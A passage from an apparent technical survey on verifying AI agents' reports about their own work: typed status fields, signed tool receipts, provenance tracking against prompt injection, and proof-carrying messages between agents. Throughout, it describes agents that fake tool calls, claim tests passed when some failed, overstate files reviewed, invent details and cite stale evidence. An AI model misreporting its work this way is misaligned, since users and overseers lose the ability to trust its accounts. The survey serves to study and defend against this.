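Claude might also return `Readme.md` when the permitted value was `README.md`, and on many systems these are different files, so the harness has to check the value again. Anthropic forbids protected health information in schemas because it stores schemas separately from messages and with weaker protection. A list of permitted values taken from a hospital's log could easily break that rule.

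A required field filled from the log also works well against omissions. In OverclaimBench, a field listing the untouched files would have disclosed every gap that agents failed to mention, and no one would have had to judge the agents' wording.

However, the reader now depends on the harness to interpret the log correctly. If the agent runs a command that merely prints "212 passed", a harness that searches for this phrase will report a pass. An honest model might detect the error but be unable to correct the field. The format therefore needs a place for the model to flag the error, most obviously a free-text comment.

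### Free text beside the typed field

A model can still make false claims in a free-text field. Suppose the harness sets `test_status` to "failed" and the model writes the `summary`. The grammar accepts almost any text in the summary, including "All tests pass". A pattern that banned digits would block "212 tests passed" but not "all tests passed". Claude's interface doesn't support a maximum length for text fields, so the schema can't limit the summary to a few words.

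If the harness fills in the typed fields first, the model will at least have the correct values in its context when it writes the summary. This may help only a little, since inserting the true activity log before the report reduced false reports only modestly in Fayyazi and colleagues' test.

But removing free text can also remove honest information. In a second test, Usman gave models support tickets for untranscribed telephone calls. When the form required choosing the customer's mood from a list, GPT-5.5 invented one in all 20 cases. It never invented a quotation, because the quotation field accepted free text and so let it write "no quote available".

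Some claims also lose much of their meaning in typed fields. For example, "The bug is probably fixed, but I could not reproduce the original error" is more useful than any single status. A product can keep such comments but display the harness's fields first and label the comments as the agent's own account. Readers can then see any contradiction between the two, although the software doesn't prevent it.

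### The dispute over reasoning

Strict formats could also make models less capable. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) brought this concern to wide attention. On school mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B scored 75.1% when answering in ordinary text but 48.9% when the prompt specified a JSON schema. Strict formats sometimes improved results on classification tasks, perhaps because they narrowed the possible answers.

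Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. On one task, GPT-3.5 Turbo always wrote its answer before its reasoning when using JSON, so the reasoning came too late to help. The same can happen in a status report if the agent writes a result before the evidence for it. Claude's interface puts required fields before optional ones, so an optional `evidence` field will come after a required `test_status` even if the schema lists `evidence` first. Making both fields required keeps them in the schema's order.

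The software company dottxt disputed the results in a reply, *Say What You Mean*. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites the reply for the argument that the comparison between constrained and unconstrained models was unfair. If the prompt and the mask both change, the test can't show which one caused the loss.

Masking can also distort the model's preferences among valid answers, which is the subject of *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024). *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a simple example. A model chooses each digit of a five-digit binary string at random, but the grammar allows only zeros after an initial zero. The valid strings are 00000 and the 16 that start with 1, so each should have a probability of 1/17. But the mask allows both digits at the first step, so the model writes 0 half the time and must then continue with zeros, which gives 00000 a probability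 of 1/2.

Masking one token at a time can also distort a status field. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.90 to "not run", 0.08 to "passed" and 0.02 to "not applicable", and the schema omits "not run". Rescaling the probabilities of the two remaining answers would give "passed" 0.80 and "not applicable" 0.20. But if "not" is a separate token, the mask allows it because it begins "not applicable". The model writes "not" with probability 0.92, and the mask then forces "applicable", so the model reports "not applicable" 92% of the time.

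An undistorted method would preserve the relative probabilities the model assigns to the valid answers. *AdapTrack* (2025) defines this goal formally. Doing this exactly generally takes too much computation, so researchers use approximations. Even a perfect method wouldn't make this report true, because the schema would still have no "not run" option.

### Recent measurements of the cost

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Across six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered scores on mathematics, science and logic problems by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it with a mask lowered them by a further 1.6. Asking three newer commercial models for a format barely lowered their scores, and some scores improved.

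Nguyen and colleagues' *Constrained Decoding* offers a partial explanation. For the same prompt and the same reasoning, the probability of a correct answer under the mask is

P′(correct) = P(correct) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

where each Z is the probability of the allowed tokens at one step. No Z can exceed 1, so the mask can't make the correct answer less likely, provided the schema allows that answer. The proviso is the same as the rule for status fields. The researchers also tested 11 open-weight models and found that constrained decoding generally matched or beat unconstrained decoding when the prompts were the same.

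*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the reverse of *The Format Tax*. Asking for JSON had little effect on three models and slightly helped two of them, but the mask lowered scores by 1.2 points on one, 4.4 on another and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. This doesn't necessarily contradict the proof, because the proof assumes that the reasoning stays the same, and a mask that also covers the reasoning can change it.

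Other results vary just as widely. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites one study that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios and another in which strict enforcement lowered scores by up to 8.7 points. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), masking helped weaker models produce correct data, but the first-attempt accuracy of Hermes 4 405B fell from 92.5% to 35.0%. In *The Format Tax*, a JSON mask did not hurt GPT-5.4-nano's mathematics, but an XML mask lowered its score by 59 points because the model wrote placeholders instead of working out the answers. Developers therefore cannot safely assume a typical loss in accuracy without testing the particular model and format.

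For small models, *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns particularly about "wrong answer, valid schema" outputs. A program that checks only the format will accept such an output, though it would have detected broken JSON.

The most reliable way to reduce the loss of accuracy is to let the model reason before the mask applies. In *The Format Tax*, answering freely and then reformatting in a second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. Letting the model think privately before it wrote the formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 and worsened it in 11. *Thinking Before Constraining*, an earlier paper by Nguyen's group (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), combines both steps in one call by switching the mask on when the model produces a trigger token. In the group's later tests, this added fewer than 15 tokens. Claude's interface similarly leaves the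 model's thinking unconstrained.

Constrained decoding should reduce performance less in an agent's status report than in most other uses, because the agent fills in a short form after the work is done. These studies measured mathematics, logic, writing and data extraction, not the accuracy of agents' reports, so developers would still need to check that the mask doesn't make the model more likely to choose a false status when a true one is available.

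## Receipts and provenance tags for tool calls

A typed field can protect only the facts in its schema, and agents write most of what they tell users in ordinary prose. To check that prose, software needs a trustworthy record of each tool call and a way to connect sentences to those records. Receipts provide the records, and provenance tags, which label a value or claim with its origin, can help connect sentences to them.

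### How a receipt works

A receipt is a record of one tool call that the harness signs with a secret key. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes NabaOS, a system that issues a receipt for every call and checks the agent's reply against them. For the command that runs the 212 tests, it would work like this:

1. The model requests the command, and the harness runs it.
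2. The harness computes a hash of the input and another of the raw output. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text, and changing a single character produces a different one.
3. A small program written for that tool extracts the key facts from the output, here "209 passed" and "3 failed".
4. The harness signs the record and stores it.
5. The model receives the output and the receipt's ID, but not the key or the full receipt.
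6. The model writes its reply and adds a list that gives each claim a category and the ID of the receipt supporting it.
7. A checker looks up each receipt, confirms the signature and compares the claim with the recorded facts.

The signature in step 4 is

signature = HMAC(key, ID | tool name | input hash | output hash | time)

HMAC is a standard function that combines a message with a secret key to produce a signature. Anyone with the key can check a signature by recomputing it. Producing a valid signature without the key is infeasible, so a model that doesn't have the key can't forge a receipt for a call that never ran.

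The published signature formula leaves out the extracted facts and the number of results, although Basu writes that changing the number would invalidate the signature. Someone who could edit the stored receipts could change "3 failed" to "0 failed" and the signature would still be valid. The harness can easily fix this by signing those fields too, or by extracting the facts again from the stored output, whose hash the signature covers.

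Signing receipts adds little if the harness keeps them where the agent can't write, because an unsigned log would support the same checks. The signature matters when the record passes through somewhere the agent can alter, such as its own messages or a file in its workspace. This is a realistic concern, since some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident faked tool calls.

Basu contrasts receipts with zero-knowledge proofs, which can show cryptographically that a particular model produced a particular output. These proofs take minutes per query, and they don't show whether the output is true, since a model that runs exactly as designed can still write a false sentence.

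### Receipts for the 40-file review

The harness would issue 32 receipts for the 40-file run, one for each of the 31 opened files and one for the tests.

| Statement in the report | Relevant receipts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "I also ran a security scanner." | None | Caught |
| "All 212 tests pass." | 209 passed, 3 failed | Caught |
| "I reviewed all 40 files." | 31 opened files | Caught only if the checker counts the receipts |
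| "The three failures are harmless." | 3 failed | Unsettled |
| "I reviewed the code and ran the tests." | 31 opened files, 1 test run | Accepted, though it misleads |

A single lookup is enough to check each of the first two statements. The claim about 40 files is harder to check because no individual receipt contradicts it. NabaOS compares a claimed number with the result count on the receipt that the model cites, and each of the 31 receipts describes only one file. The checker would have to count the receipts for different files and compare the total with the request. This count would be reliable because the harness issues exactly one receipt per call, but the checks that Basu describes don't include it.

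The last statement is an omission. NabaOS can detect when a reply leaves out a call that has a receipt, so it could flag a report that never mentions the test run. But work that the agent didn't do, such as reading the other nine files, leaves no receipt.

### Sorting claims by their evidence

NabaOS checks different kinds of claims in different ways. Basu took the categories from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, which classified the ways people come to know things.

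| Category | Example | What the checker confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Direct output | "Alice sent you 3 emails." | The count and the sender match the receipt |
| Inference | "Alice seems worried about the deadline." | The emails behind the inference exist |
| Outside source | "Reuters expects interest rates to rise." | The agent fetched a Reuters page |
| Absence | "No emails matched your search." | The tool returned no results |
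| Ungrounded | A claim with no evidence | Nothing; it flags the claim as unverifiable |

A sixth category covers analogies and comparisons. Sorting claims into categories helps with a claim like "Alice seems worried", which isn't in the tool's output but may be a reasonable reading of her emails. A checker that can only accept or reject claims would have to either treat this one as verified or throw it out. NabaOS can label it as the agent's inference and leave the user to judge. The label is little evidence that the inference is good, though, because the checker confirms only that the emails exist. "Alice seems delighted about the deadline" would pass the same test.

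The weakest part of the design is that the model writes these tags itself. About 92% of Claude's replies included the required list, as did 88% of GPT-4's and 85% of those from open-weight models. NabaOS treats a reply without the list as entirely ungrounded. The problem is more serious when the model supplies a list but labels an inference as direct output, because the checker can then only roughly compare the sentence with the recorded facts. Basu acknowledges that a consistently dishonest model could exploit this, but notes that the checks for invented calls and wrong counts would still work because they don't depend on the tags.

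### How well NabaOS detected false claims

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 synthetic scenarios, divided equally among English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish. Two-thirds contained an error that Basu planted by altering a correct reply, for example by changing "3 emails" to "5 emails" or by replacing a list of results with "no results found". The comparison below is with a small classifier that looked for signs of hallucination in the reply.

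| Planted error (200 of each) | NabaOS detected | Classifier detected |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tool call | 94.2% | 65% |
| False claim that nothing was found | 91.3% | 60% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% | 68% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% | 71% |
| Inference stated as fact | 82.3% | 72% |
| Invented source | 78.4% | 58% |

NabaOS wrongly flagged 4% of the correct replies, compared with 10% for the classifier, and added less than 15 milliseconds per reply. It worked almost as well in other languages as in English. In Mandarin, it detected 88.7% of errors, while the classifier detected 55.1%. Checking against records has this advantage because a receipt contains the same count whatever language the reply is in.

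The published figures are slightly inconsistent. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six types of error appeared equally often, so the overall rate should equal the average of the six rates in the table, which is 87.2%. The 94.2% rate also can't come from a single pass over 200 cases, which would give a multiple of 0.5%. The rates could be averages over several runs or models, but Basu doesn't specify any, so they are best read as rough estimates.

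A 4% false alarm rate would also cause more trouble in practice than in the test. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies contain a false claim. At the overall rates, NabaOS would catch 18 of them but also flag 39 of the 980 correct replies. About two in three warnings would then be mistaken, and users may start to ignore them.

### Why exact lookups miss cases

Basu describes the checks for invented calls, wrong counts and false absences as deterministic, yet NabaOS missed between about 6% and 12% of these errors. The lookup itself should always give the same answer. But before it can happen, the software has to find the claim in the reply and link it to the right receipt, and afterwards it has to compare the two values correctly. If these steps succeed or fail independently,

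P(caught) = P(claim found) × P(right receipt) × P(correct comparison)

With a 97% success rate at each step, the system would catch only 91% of the errors.

NabaOS sometimes misread large Chinese numbers, which are grouped by ten thousands, when it compared them with the digits in a receipt. It also missed some fabricated tool calls, which is harder to explain. Basu planted these errors by inserting the ID of a call that didn't exist, and looking up such an ID should fail every time. The misses presumably came from an earlier step, such as a missing or malformed list of claims, but the paper doesn't break them down by cause.

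Real agents would probably be harder to check. An agent that never ran the tests is likely to write "I ran the tests" without an ID, so the software has to recognise from the wording that this is a claim about a tool call.

The results also call for caution because a single author designed both the system and the test, and the planted errors closely match the fields that a receipt contains. Basu acknowledges that real hallucinations may be subtler. For example, the agent that reported "Done" after uploading its work to the wrong branch had carried out each step, so it would have had valid receipts for all of them.

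### Receipts in ZeroClaw

singlerider (2026), in *feat(agent): HMAC tool execution receipts for hallucination detection*, adapted Basu's design for ZeroClaw, an open-source agent that people can use through chat services such as Telegram and Slack. The project merged the code on 20 April 2026. It could generate and verify receipts, but no other part of the program switched it on, so ZeroClaw issued none. According to the documentation, the model "cannot claim to have run a tool it didn't run". A later issue on ZeroClaw's code repository corrected this: "It can; nothing is checking."

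A second change connected the missing parts on 5 May (singlerider, 2026, *feat(agent,config): activate HMAC tool receipts*). Receipts are still off by default and work only in chat channels, not on the command line.

When an operator turns on tool receipts, ZeroClaw signs the tool's name, arguments and result along with the time, and appends the receipt to the result that the model reads. According to the project's documentation, *Tool Receipts*, one key covers every channel and conversation until the program restarts. The program then generates a new key, after which nobody can verify the old receipts. The key stays in the program's memory, so outsiders can never verify a receipt.

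By default, the user sees no receipts unless the model repeats them, which its instructions tell it to do. The operator can also turn on a separate message that lists them. After a question about the weather, the list would contain a line such as

`weather: zc-receipt-1774608496-gzpEBuUI…`

This shows the user that a tool called "weather" ran and when, but not which city the agent asked about or what temperature the tool returned. For the 40-file review, the list would have 31 lines for opened files, without file names. A patient user could count them and find that nine were missing, but this is hardly a practical safeguard.

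The list may also leave out calls that matter. According to the documentation, ZeroClaw signs every call, including blocked ones, but reviewers of the April code found that it signed only successful calls. Test programs normally exit with an error code when a test fails. If the harness counts that as an unsuccessful call, the run with three failing tests would have no receipt.

Neither change added a check on the model's reply, which is a larger gap. The issue had deferred this check, partly because the developers still had to decide whether a bad receipt should stop the reply, trigger a warning or only be logged. ZeroClaw's documentation nevertheless describes the program as detecting mismatches.

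Such a check would need to do more than verify the signature, which matches only the exact result. If the weather tool returned a block of data and the model wrote "16°C and sunny", verifying those words against the signature would fail, just as it would for "25°C and sunny". The check would have to retrieve the original result and work out whether the model's sentence agrees with it.

IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), a draft specification, uses public-key signatures, so anyone with the issuer's public key can verify a receipt offline. The receipts record the tool's name, the time and whether a policy allowed the call, but omit the full request to protect private data. An auditor could confirm that the harness had allowed a test command, but would need another record to learn that three tests had failed.

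### Tags that software attaches to values

In NabaOS, the model states where each claim came from. Software can instead track the origin of values as the agent handles them. Two systems already do this to defend against prompt injection.

Google DeepMind introduced one of these, CaMeL, in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026) that CaMeL divides the work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task, without seeing any outside content. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text and extracts what the program needs. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its sources and the people allowed to read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these tags against the developer's policies. An instruction hidden in an email can therefore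 corrupt a value, but it can't add a step to the program.

Microsoft's system, FIDES, gives each piece of data a label for trustworthiness and another for confidentiality. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) defines how labels combine. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both.

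Before a tool call that could do harm, FIDES checks the data's labels and blocks the call if untrusted data could have influenced it. FIDES can also hide untrusted data from the main model by storing it in a variable, which the model refers to by name. In AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection, FIDES with its policies on stopped every attack that violated those policies, while 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent.

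### What tracking costs

In tests by Costa and colleagues, both systems considerably reduced how many AgentDojo tasks GPT-4o completed, even though the tasks contained no attacks.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
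| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Some of these failures were intended. Many banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies forbid. Others happened because GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary calls, and better models make fewer such mistakes. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES's score on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent results for CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance and other professional tasks from AssetOpsBench. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This is partly because the privileged model has to write the program before it sees any results, so it needs an exact description of what each tool will return.

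Peters-Gill and colleagues left out another 29 tasks because nobody could complete them as written. On those tasks, the judge would in effect have graded how the agent reported an unavoidable failure. Excluding them was sensible for measuring task success, but they would have revealed the most about whether CaMeL changes how honestly agents report their actions.

### What tracking would add to reports

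Neither system is designed to make reports true. FIDES treats a reply to the user as harmless by default and checks only tool calls. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* announced an experimental version for the company's agent software in May 2026. It advises developers that they don't need FIDES if "the worst case is a wrong answer, not a wrong action", a distinction that puts false reports among the wrong answers.

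Developers could still adapt the method to reports. Costa and colleagues note that the policy check can cover every action the agent takes, including its final reply. FIDES already replaces variable names in tool calls with stored values, and it could do the same in reports. The model would write a variable name where the number of passed tests belongs, and the software would insert 209 and mark it as coming from the test tool. If the model typed "40 files" itself, the number would have no mark, so users could tell it from a measured one.

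Tags are much less informative for ordinary sentences. Software can't see which parts of the context a model used to write a sentence, so FIDES gives the model's output the combined labels of everything in the context. By the end of the 40-file run, the context contains 31 files and the test results. "Three tests failed" and "all tests pass" would both be tagged with all of these sources. Costa and colleagues describe research that narrows the label by finding which messages actually influenced an answer, but the same messages can also influence a false answer.

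A model that writes its own tags can connect a particular sentence to a particular receipt, but it may get the connection wrong or misrepresent it. Software applies labels consistently, but only to whole messages and values, and it relies on developers to label the sources correctly. In Microsoft's version, any tool that a developer forgets to label counts as trusted. A sensible way to combine the two is to have the model propose a receipt for each claim and software check it, which is roughly how NabaOS handles direct output.

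Content can be false even when its tag is correct. An email could contain a hidden instruction to return an empty summary, and the quarantined model might follow it. FIDES would correctly label the summary as untrusted, but the agent could still report that there was nothing important in the inbox.

CaMeL's fixed program might help more with the 40-file report than its tags do. If the program loops over all 40 files, the interpreter opens every one unless an error stops it, so the agent can't stop unnoticed after 31. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks such programs before they run and can reject one that lacks a required step. But the privileged model could still write a program that reads only a sample of the files, and jobs such as debugging are hard to plan before seeing any results.

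### From a genuine receipt to a true sentence

Suppose the receipt for the test run is genuine and the agent cites it for four different sentences.

| Sentence | Receipt valid? | Sentence true? |
|---|---|---|
| "I ran the tests." | Yes | Yes |
| "209 tests passed and 3 failed." | Yes | Yes |
| "All 209 tests pass." | Yes | No, there are 212 and 3 fail |
| "The code is ready for release." | Yes | The receipt can't settle it |

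The signature is equally valid in all four cases because it covers the call, not the sentence. "All 209 tests pass" even contains a number copied correctly from the tool, so a provenance tag on the number would be correct too. A sentence about a result is true if three conditions hold:

receipt is genuine + tool's output is correct + output supports the sentence → sentence is true

Cryptography can establish only that the receipt is genuine. According to ZeroClaw's early documentation, receipts don't prove that the output is "semantically correct". A faked test summary or the output of a faulty tool would still get a genuine receipt. In Basu's test, 98.7% of claims marked "Fully Verified" were true, and most of the rest were false because the tool had returned wrong data.

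A rule can check whether a tool's output supports a reported count or test status, but not whether it supports a paraphrase or a judgement about release. If "All 209 tests pass" is false, a "verified" mark beside it could make it more convincing than it would be with no receipt, unless the recorded result also appears there.

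## Claims that one agent passes to another

Agents often report to another agent instead of a person. For example, a coding agent tells a release agent that the tests passed, and the release agent publishes the code. The release agent usually receives the message without the log, so it can't check the claim even if the coding agent's harness recorded everything. NabaOS's receipts don't solve this, because only someone with the secret key can verify them.

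### How a false claim spreads

Once the release agent accepts a false "tests passed", it may write "all checks complete" to a third agent, which announces the release to customers. The claim looks better established at each step, although nobody has checked it. *Maat* (2026), which proposes checks on messages between agents, gives the example of an invented discount that leads to an incorrect invoice. It also notes that later agents can amplify an early error because they reuse earlier output.

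In failed runs, later agents rarely correct an earlier error, even when the record contradicts it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of systems with several agents. In 26% of them, the first error was a fabrication, such as a lookup or check that the agent had never performed. In 68 runs, something in the record contradicted the first error before the run failed, but agents acted on the contradiction in only seven. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. The sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how often agents catch such errors and recover.

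Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, gave five models questions along with the evidence needed to answer them, and compared the models' answers with and without a message from another agent. Of 2,667 questions that the models could answer correctly without the message, they got 297 (11.1%) wrong after seeing it. The highest error rate for any combination of model and benchmark was 32%. In 77 of 82 audited cases, the model had adopted the other agent's specific wrong answer.

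Neither relabelling the message as "unverified tool output" nor adding an instruction to prioritise the evidence made a measurable difference. Discarding every message would sacrifice accuracy, because removing the other agent's message when it was right lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. The experiment used factual questions and database queries, not claims about actions, but a release agent usually has even less evidence of its own about whether the tests passed.

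Authenticating the sender doesn't help either. A digital signature on "the tests passed" shows which agent sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way, but the signature is still valid if that agent is mistaken or lying.

*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) estimates that the probability of a false statement going undetected rises from 24.6% to 89.3% along a chain of agents, which is also a reason to check claims early.

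### How Proof-Carrying Messages work

Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, describes Proof-Carrying Messages, a protocol in which an agent attaches evidence to its claims. The name comes from proof-carrying code, where the supplier of an untrusted program includes a proof that the program is safe. In PCM, the "proof" is a record of an event, written by a service that the agent can't control. That service, called the signer, holds all the keys. When agent A wants to tell agent B something, the protocol works like this:

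1. A asks to make a tool call. The signer decides whether to allow it, asking a named person if the policy requires approval, and records the decision.
2. Either A or a separate program, the executor, runs the call and reports the result to the signer.
3. The signer adds the result to a log that A can't write to, along with who reported it.
4. A writes its message. For each claim, it selects the log records that support the claim and attaches them.
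5. The signer confirms that A is the sender named in the message, adds the time and a unique number, and signs it. It doesn't check whether the claims are true.
6. Software on B's side checks the signature, the records and each claim, using public keys that B already has. It doesn't need to contact A or the signer.

B must be able to tell that the attached records really come from the log, without receiving the whole log. The signer therefore arranges the log as a Merkle tree. It hashes each record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, which it signs. To show that a record belongs to a log of n records, A supplies at most

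⌈log₂ n⌉ hashes

and B uses them to recompute the final hash. A log of nine records needs at most four hashes, and a log of a million needs 20. If A alters the record, the result no longer matches.

PCM can check only four types of claim: that a test command succeeded, that a named person approved a call, that the agent reached a certain internet host, and that it wrote a certain file. "I reviewed all 40 files" fits none of these types. Agent A could still put that sentence in the message's free text, where the signature would cover it but no rule would check it.

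### Proven, unproven and failed

Each claim gets one of three results. It is **proven** if the evidence is valid and a record from someone other than the agent that made the claim shows that it is true. It is **unproven** if that agent attached no evidence, or if the evidence is only the agent's word or too weak to decide the matter. It has **failed** if it is malformed, its evidence is invalid, or no attached record supports it.

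B's software then combines these results into a verdict on the message. It rejects the message if any claim failed. If no claim failed but some are unproven, the verdict is "accept-unproven", and B should treat the unproven claims as testimony. B can also require certain claims and reject any message that doesn't prove them.

The middle result keeps PCM from treating an honest agent that lacks evidence as a liar. When Ghosh removed the evidence from 60 honest messages, the software marked all 60 as accept-unproven. But an agent can also avoid rejection by inventing an event and attaching no evidence, so the protection depends on what B does with unproven claims. Ghosh suggests labelling them as the sender's word before B's model reads them. The experiment by Gong and colleagues gives reason to doubt that a label is enough, so it is probably safer to have code block any important action that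 depends on an unproven claim.

### Self-reported and independently executed results

In PCM, an agent's own report never proves a claim, even if the signer has recorded it. Suppose A runs the 212 tests itself and tells the signer that they passed. The log then contains an authentic record, but only of what A reported. PCM marks this result T1, and the claim remains unproven. If the executor runs the tests and reports the result, the signer marks it T2, and a T2 result can prove the claim.

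The signer sets the mark based on which program reported the result, so A can't turn a T1 result into a T2 result by writing "T2" in its report. Ghosh proves that no claim resting only on T1 results can come out as proven, as long as the signer and executor behave correctly and the cryptography holds. In the benchmark, all 72 such claims came out unproven.

The executor must also have run a real test. A command such as `pytest || true` exits with a success code whether or not the tests pass, so PCM accepts only a single plain command that begins with one of 42 listed test programs. In the example with three failing tests, the test program would exit with an error, the executor would record a failure, and A's claim that the tests passed would fail the check.

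This doesn't rule out a meaningless test. Some test programs report success even when the options they are given select no tests, and an agent may be able to edit the configuration file that determines which tests run. B therefore has to compare the command with the ones it accepts, and even a matching command doesn't establish that the tests cover the feature B cares about.

### The refund example

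In Ghosh's main example, agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on order 81. A says that Alice approved refunds of up to $200 for this order, that the refund tests passed, and that A fetched the order from the company's server. Without PCM, A's message is B's only evidence for these three claims.

With PCM, A asks the signer for permission to request such refunds, and the signer asks Alice to approve the exact terms. When she approves, the signer issues a grant, a signed permission limited to order 81, $200 and one hour. A attaches the grant to its request, along with records of the original call, the signer's question and Alice's answer, and the outcome depends on what A sends.

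| Message from A | Verdict |
|---|---|
| $120 refund with Alice's approval | Accept |
| The same, plus "the tests passed" without evidence | Accept-unproven |
| The same, plus A's own record of a passing test | Accept-unproven |
| The same, plus the executor's record of a passing test | Accept |
| $120 refund with one record's hash altered | Reject |
| $500 refund with Alice's approval of up to $200 | Reject |

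All three approval records are necessary because A names its own calls. It could name a harmless file-reading call "refund-81-approved" and ask Alice to approve that. An early draft of PCM checked only her answer, so it would have counted this as proof. Another version accepted a real approval of a $5 refund as support for a $50 request if B relied only on the verdict. PCM now lets B require proof that the approval covers the current request.

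A can prove the third claim with a record of a successful connection to the server, but not with a record of an attempted connection. Neither record would show that A described the order correctly in its message.

### How many false messages PCM accepted

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages from runs with real test programs, web requests and file writes. Of these, 712 contained lies of 16 types, including invented events, altered records, reused messages and expired permissions. PCM rejected 626 of the lies, marked 76 as accept-unproven and accepted 10 (1.4%). If B had also acted on unproven messages, it would have acted on 86 of the lies, or about 12%.

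For comparison, Ghosh estimated how many lies other protocols would let through.

| Protocol | What the receiver can check | Lies accepted (of 712) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain A2A, Google's protocol for messages between agents | Nothing | 712 |
| A2A with signed Agent Cards | The sender's published profile | 712 |
| uAgents | The sender's signature and the intended recipient | 702 |
| RFC 9421 with replay checks | The sender's signature and whether the message is a repeat | 682 |
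| SCITT receipts | Whether the attached records are in a trusted log | 550 |
| Verifiable Intent | Signed authority for a purchase | 509 |
| AP2 | Signed authority for a purchase | 504 |
| AP2, SCITT and RFC 9421 together | All of their checks | 365 |
| PCM | Claims against records from others | 10 |

These are models that Ghosh built from the protocols' specifications, not tests of the software. The comparison is also uneven because most of the protocols have another purpose. AP2 and Verifiable Intent, for example, deal with payments, so they caught none of the 450 lies about tests, hosts and files. The SCITT result is more informative. SCITT can establish that a record is genuine, but it has no rule for deciding whether the record supports the claim, so an agent can cite a genuine record when it lies.

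Checking a message took about a millisecond. Messages with one claim were typically 4 to 6 kilobytes, about 7 to 13 times their size without proof, and the sender had to wait about a second for the signer to sign the updated log. PCM accepted 69 of the 83 messages from honest senders, marked 12 as accept-unproven because the senders didn't ask it to check that an approval covered the request, and rejected two. In those two, the agent had reached the host but received a "page not found" error, which PCM treated as a failed call.

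Ghosh set four goals before the first run. PCM missed two, which were to accept no lies and to prove at least 99% of honest claims. It met the other two, since self-reported results never proved a claim and two separately written verifiers agreed on every message.

Ghosh designed both the protocol and the benchmark, so the low error rate calls for some caution. Ghosh labelled each message by what had happened in the run, not by PCM's verdict, which removes one source of bias. But PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies in the first run, and 13 of those exposed flaws that Ghosh fixed before testing again on mostly the same messages. The final result is therefore good evidence that the fixes work, but weaker evidence about kinds of lie that Ghosh didn't think of. The 1.4% rate also depends on how many lies of each type the benchmark contains.

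### Stale evidence

All 10 accepted lies relied on stale evidence, a true record of something that later stopped being true. In five, a test suite passed, the code changed, and the suite then failed, but the agent cited the earlier pass. In the other five, the agent wrote a file, overwrote it, and cited the first version. PCM correctly established that the test had passed and that the agent had written the file, but B would need the current test result and the current file contents.

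That takes two premises:

the tests passed at time t + nothing relevant has changed since t → the tests would pass now

PCM can prove the first but not the second, which is a claim of absence, because the sender chooses which records to attach. An agent that ran the suite twice can attach the record of the pass and leave the failure out of the evidence, and the receiver can't tell from the message that anything is missing.

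B can reduce the risk by refusing evidence older than a few minutes, or older than the last change it knows about. Neither rule helps if the code has changed since the test without B's knowledge and the evidence is still recent enough to accept. Claims about files are easier to check. If B has the file, it can compute the hash and compare it with the one in the claim.

Ghosh has designed two further remedies but not yet tested them. In the first, the agent must attach every record from the cited call up to the message, and each record contains the hash of the one before, so the agent can't leave out a later failure. This method adds about a kilobyte per record and doesn't reveal changes made by other programs or in other runs. In the second, the executor tests a fresh copy of a specific version of the code and records that version's identifier. The release agent can then check whether the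 identifier matches the version it is about to publish. The second remedy seems better for tests because it ties the result to the code instead of to a time.

### Trust in the signer

PCM requires B to trust the signer instead of the agent, and B can't check the signer from a message. Anyone who steals the signer's key can forge messages, permissions and log records. The executor has to be reliable too. If it records a web request under the name of the tool that runs commands, a successful request could count as a passing test.

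Software outside the model can produce false accounts. Wang and colleagues found that in 25 of 58 failed runs of one system, a content filter stopped the main agent and the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

If agents A and B belong to different companies and A's company also runs the signer, B's company has to trust A's company not to alter the records. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving a call should sign the receipt instead. A payment company, for example, would sign a record of the payment request it received, encrypt the record so that only the agent's owner could read it, and post it to a public log. Neither the agent nor the company running it could then forge the payment company's receipt.

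This arrangement requires every service to cooperate, and Figuera acknowledges that services currently have no reason to do so. A dishonest service could also help the agent's operator fabricate a receipt. Tests on the company's own computers may involve no outside service, so the receiver would still need to trust an executor like PCM's.

### Draft standards for signed receipts

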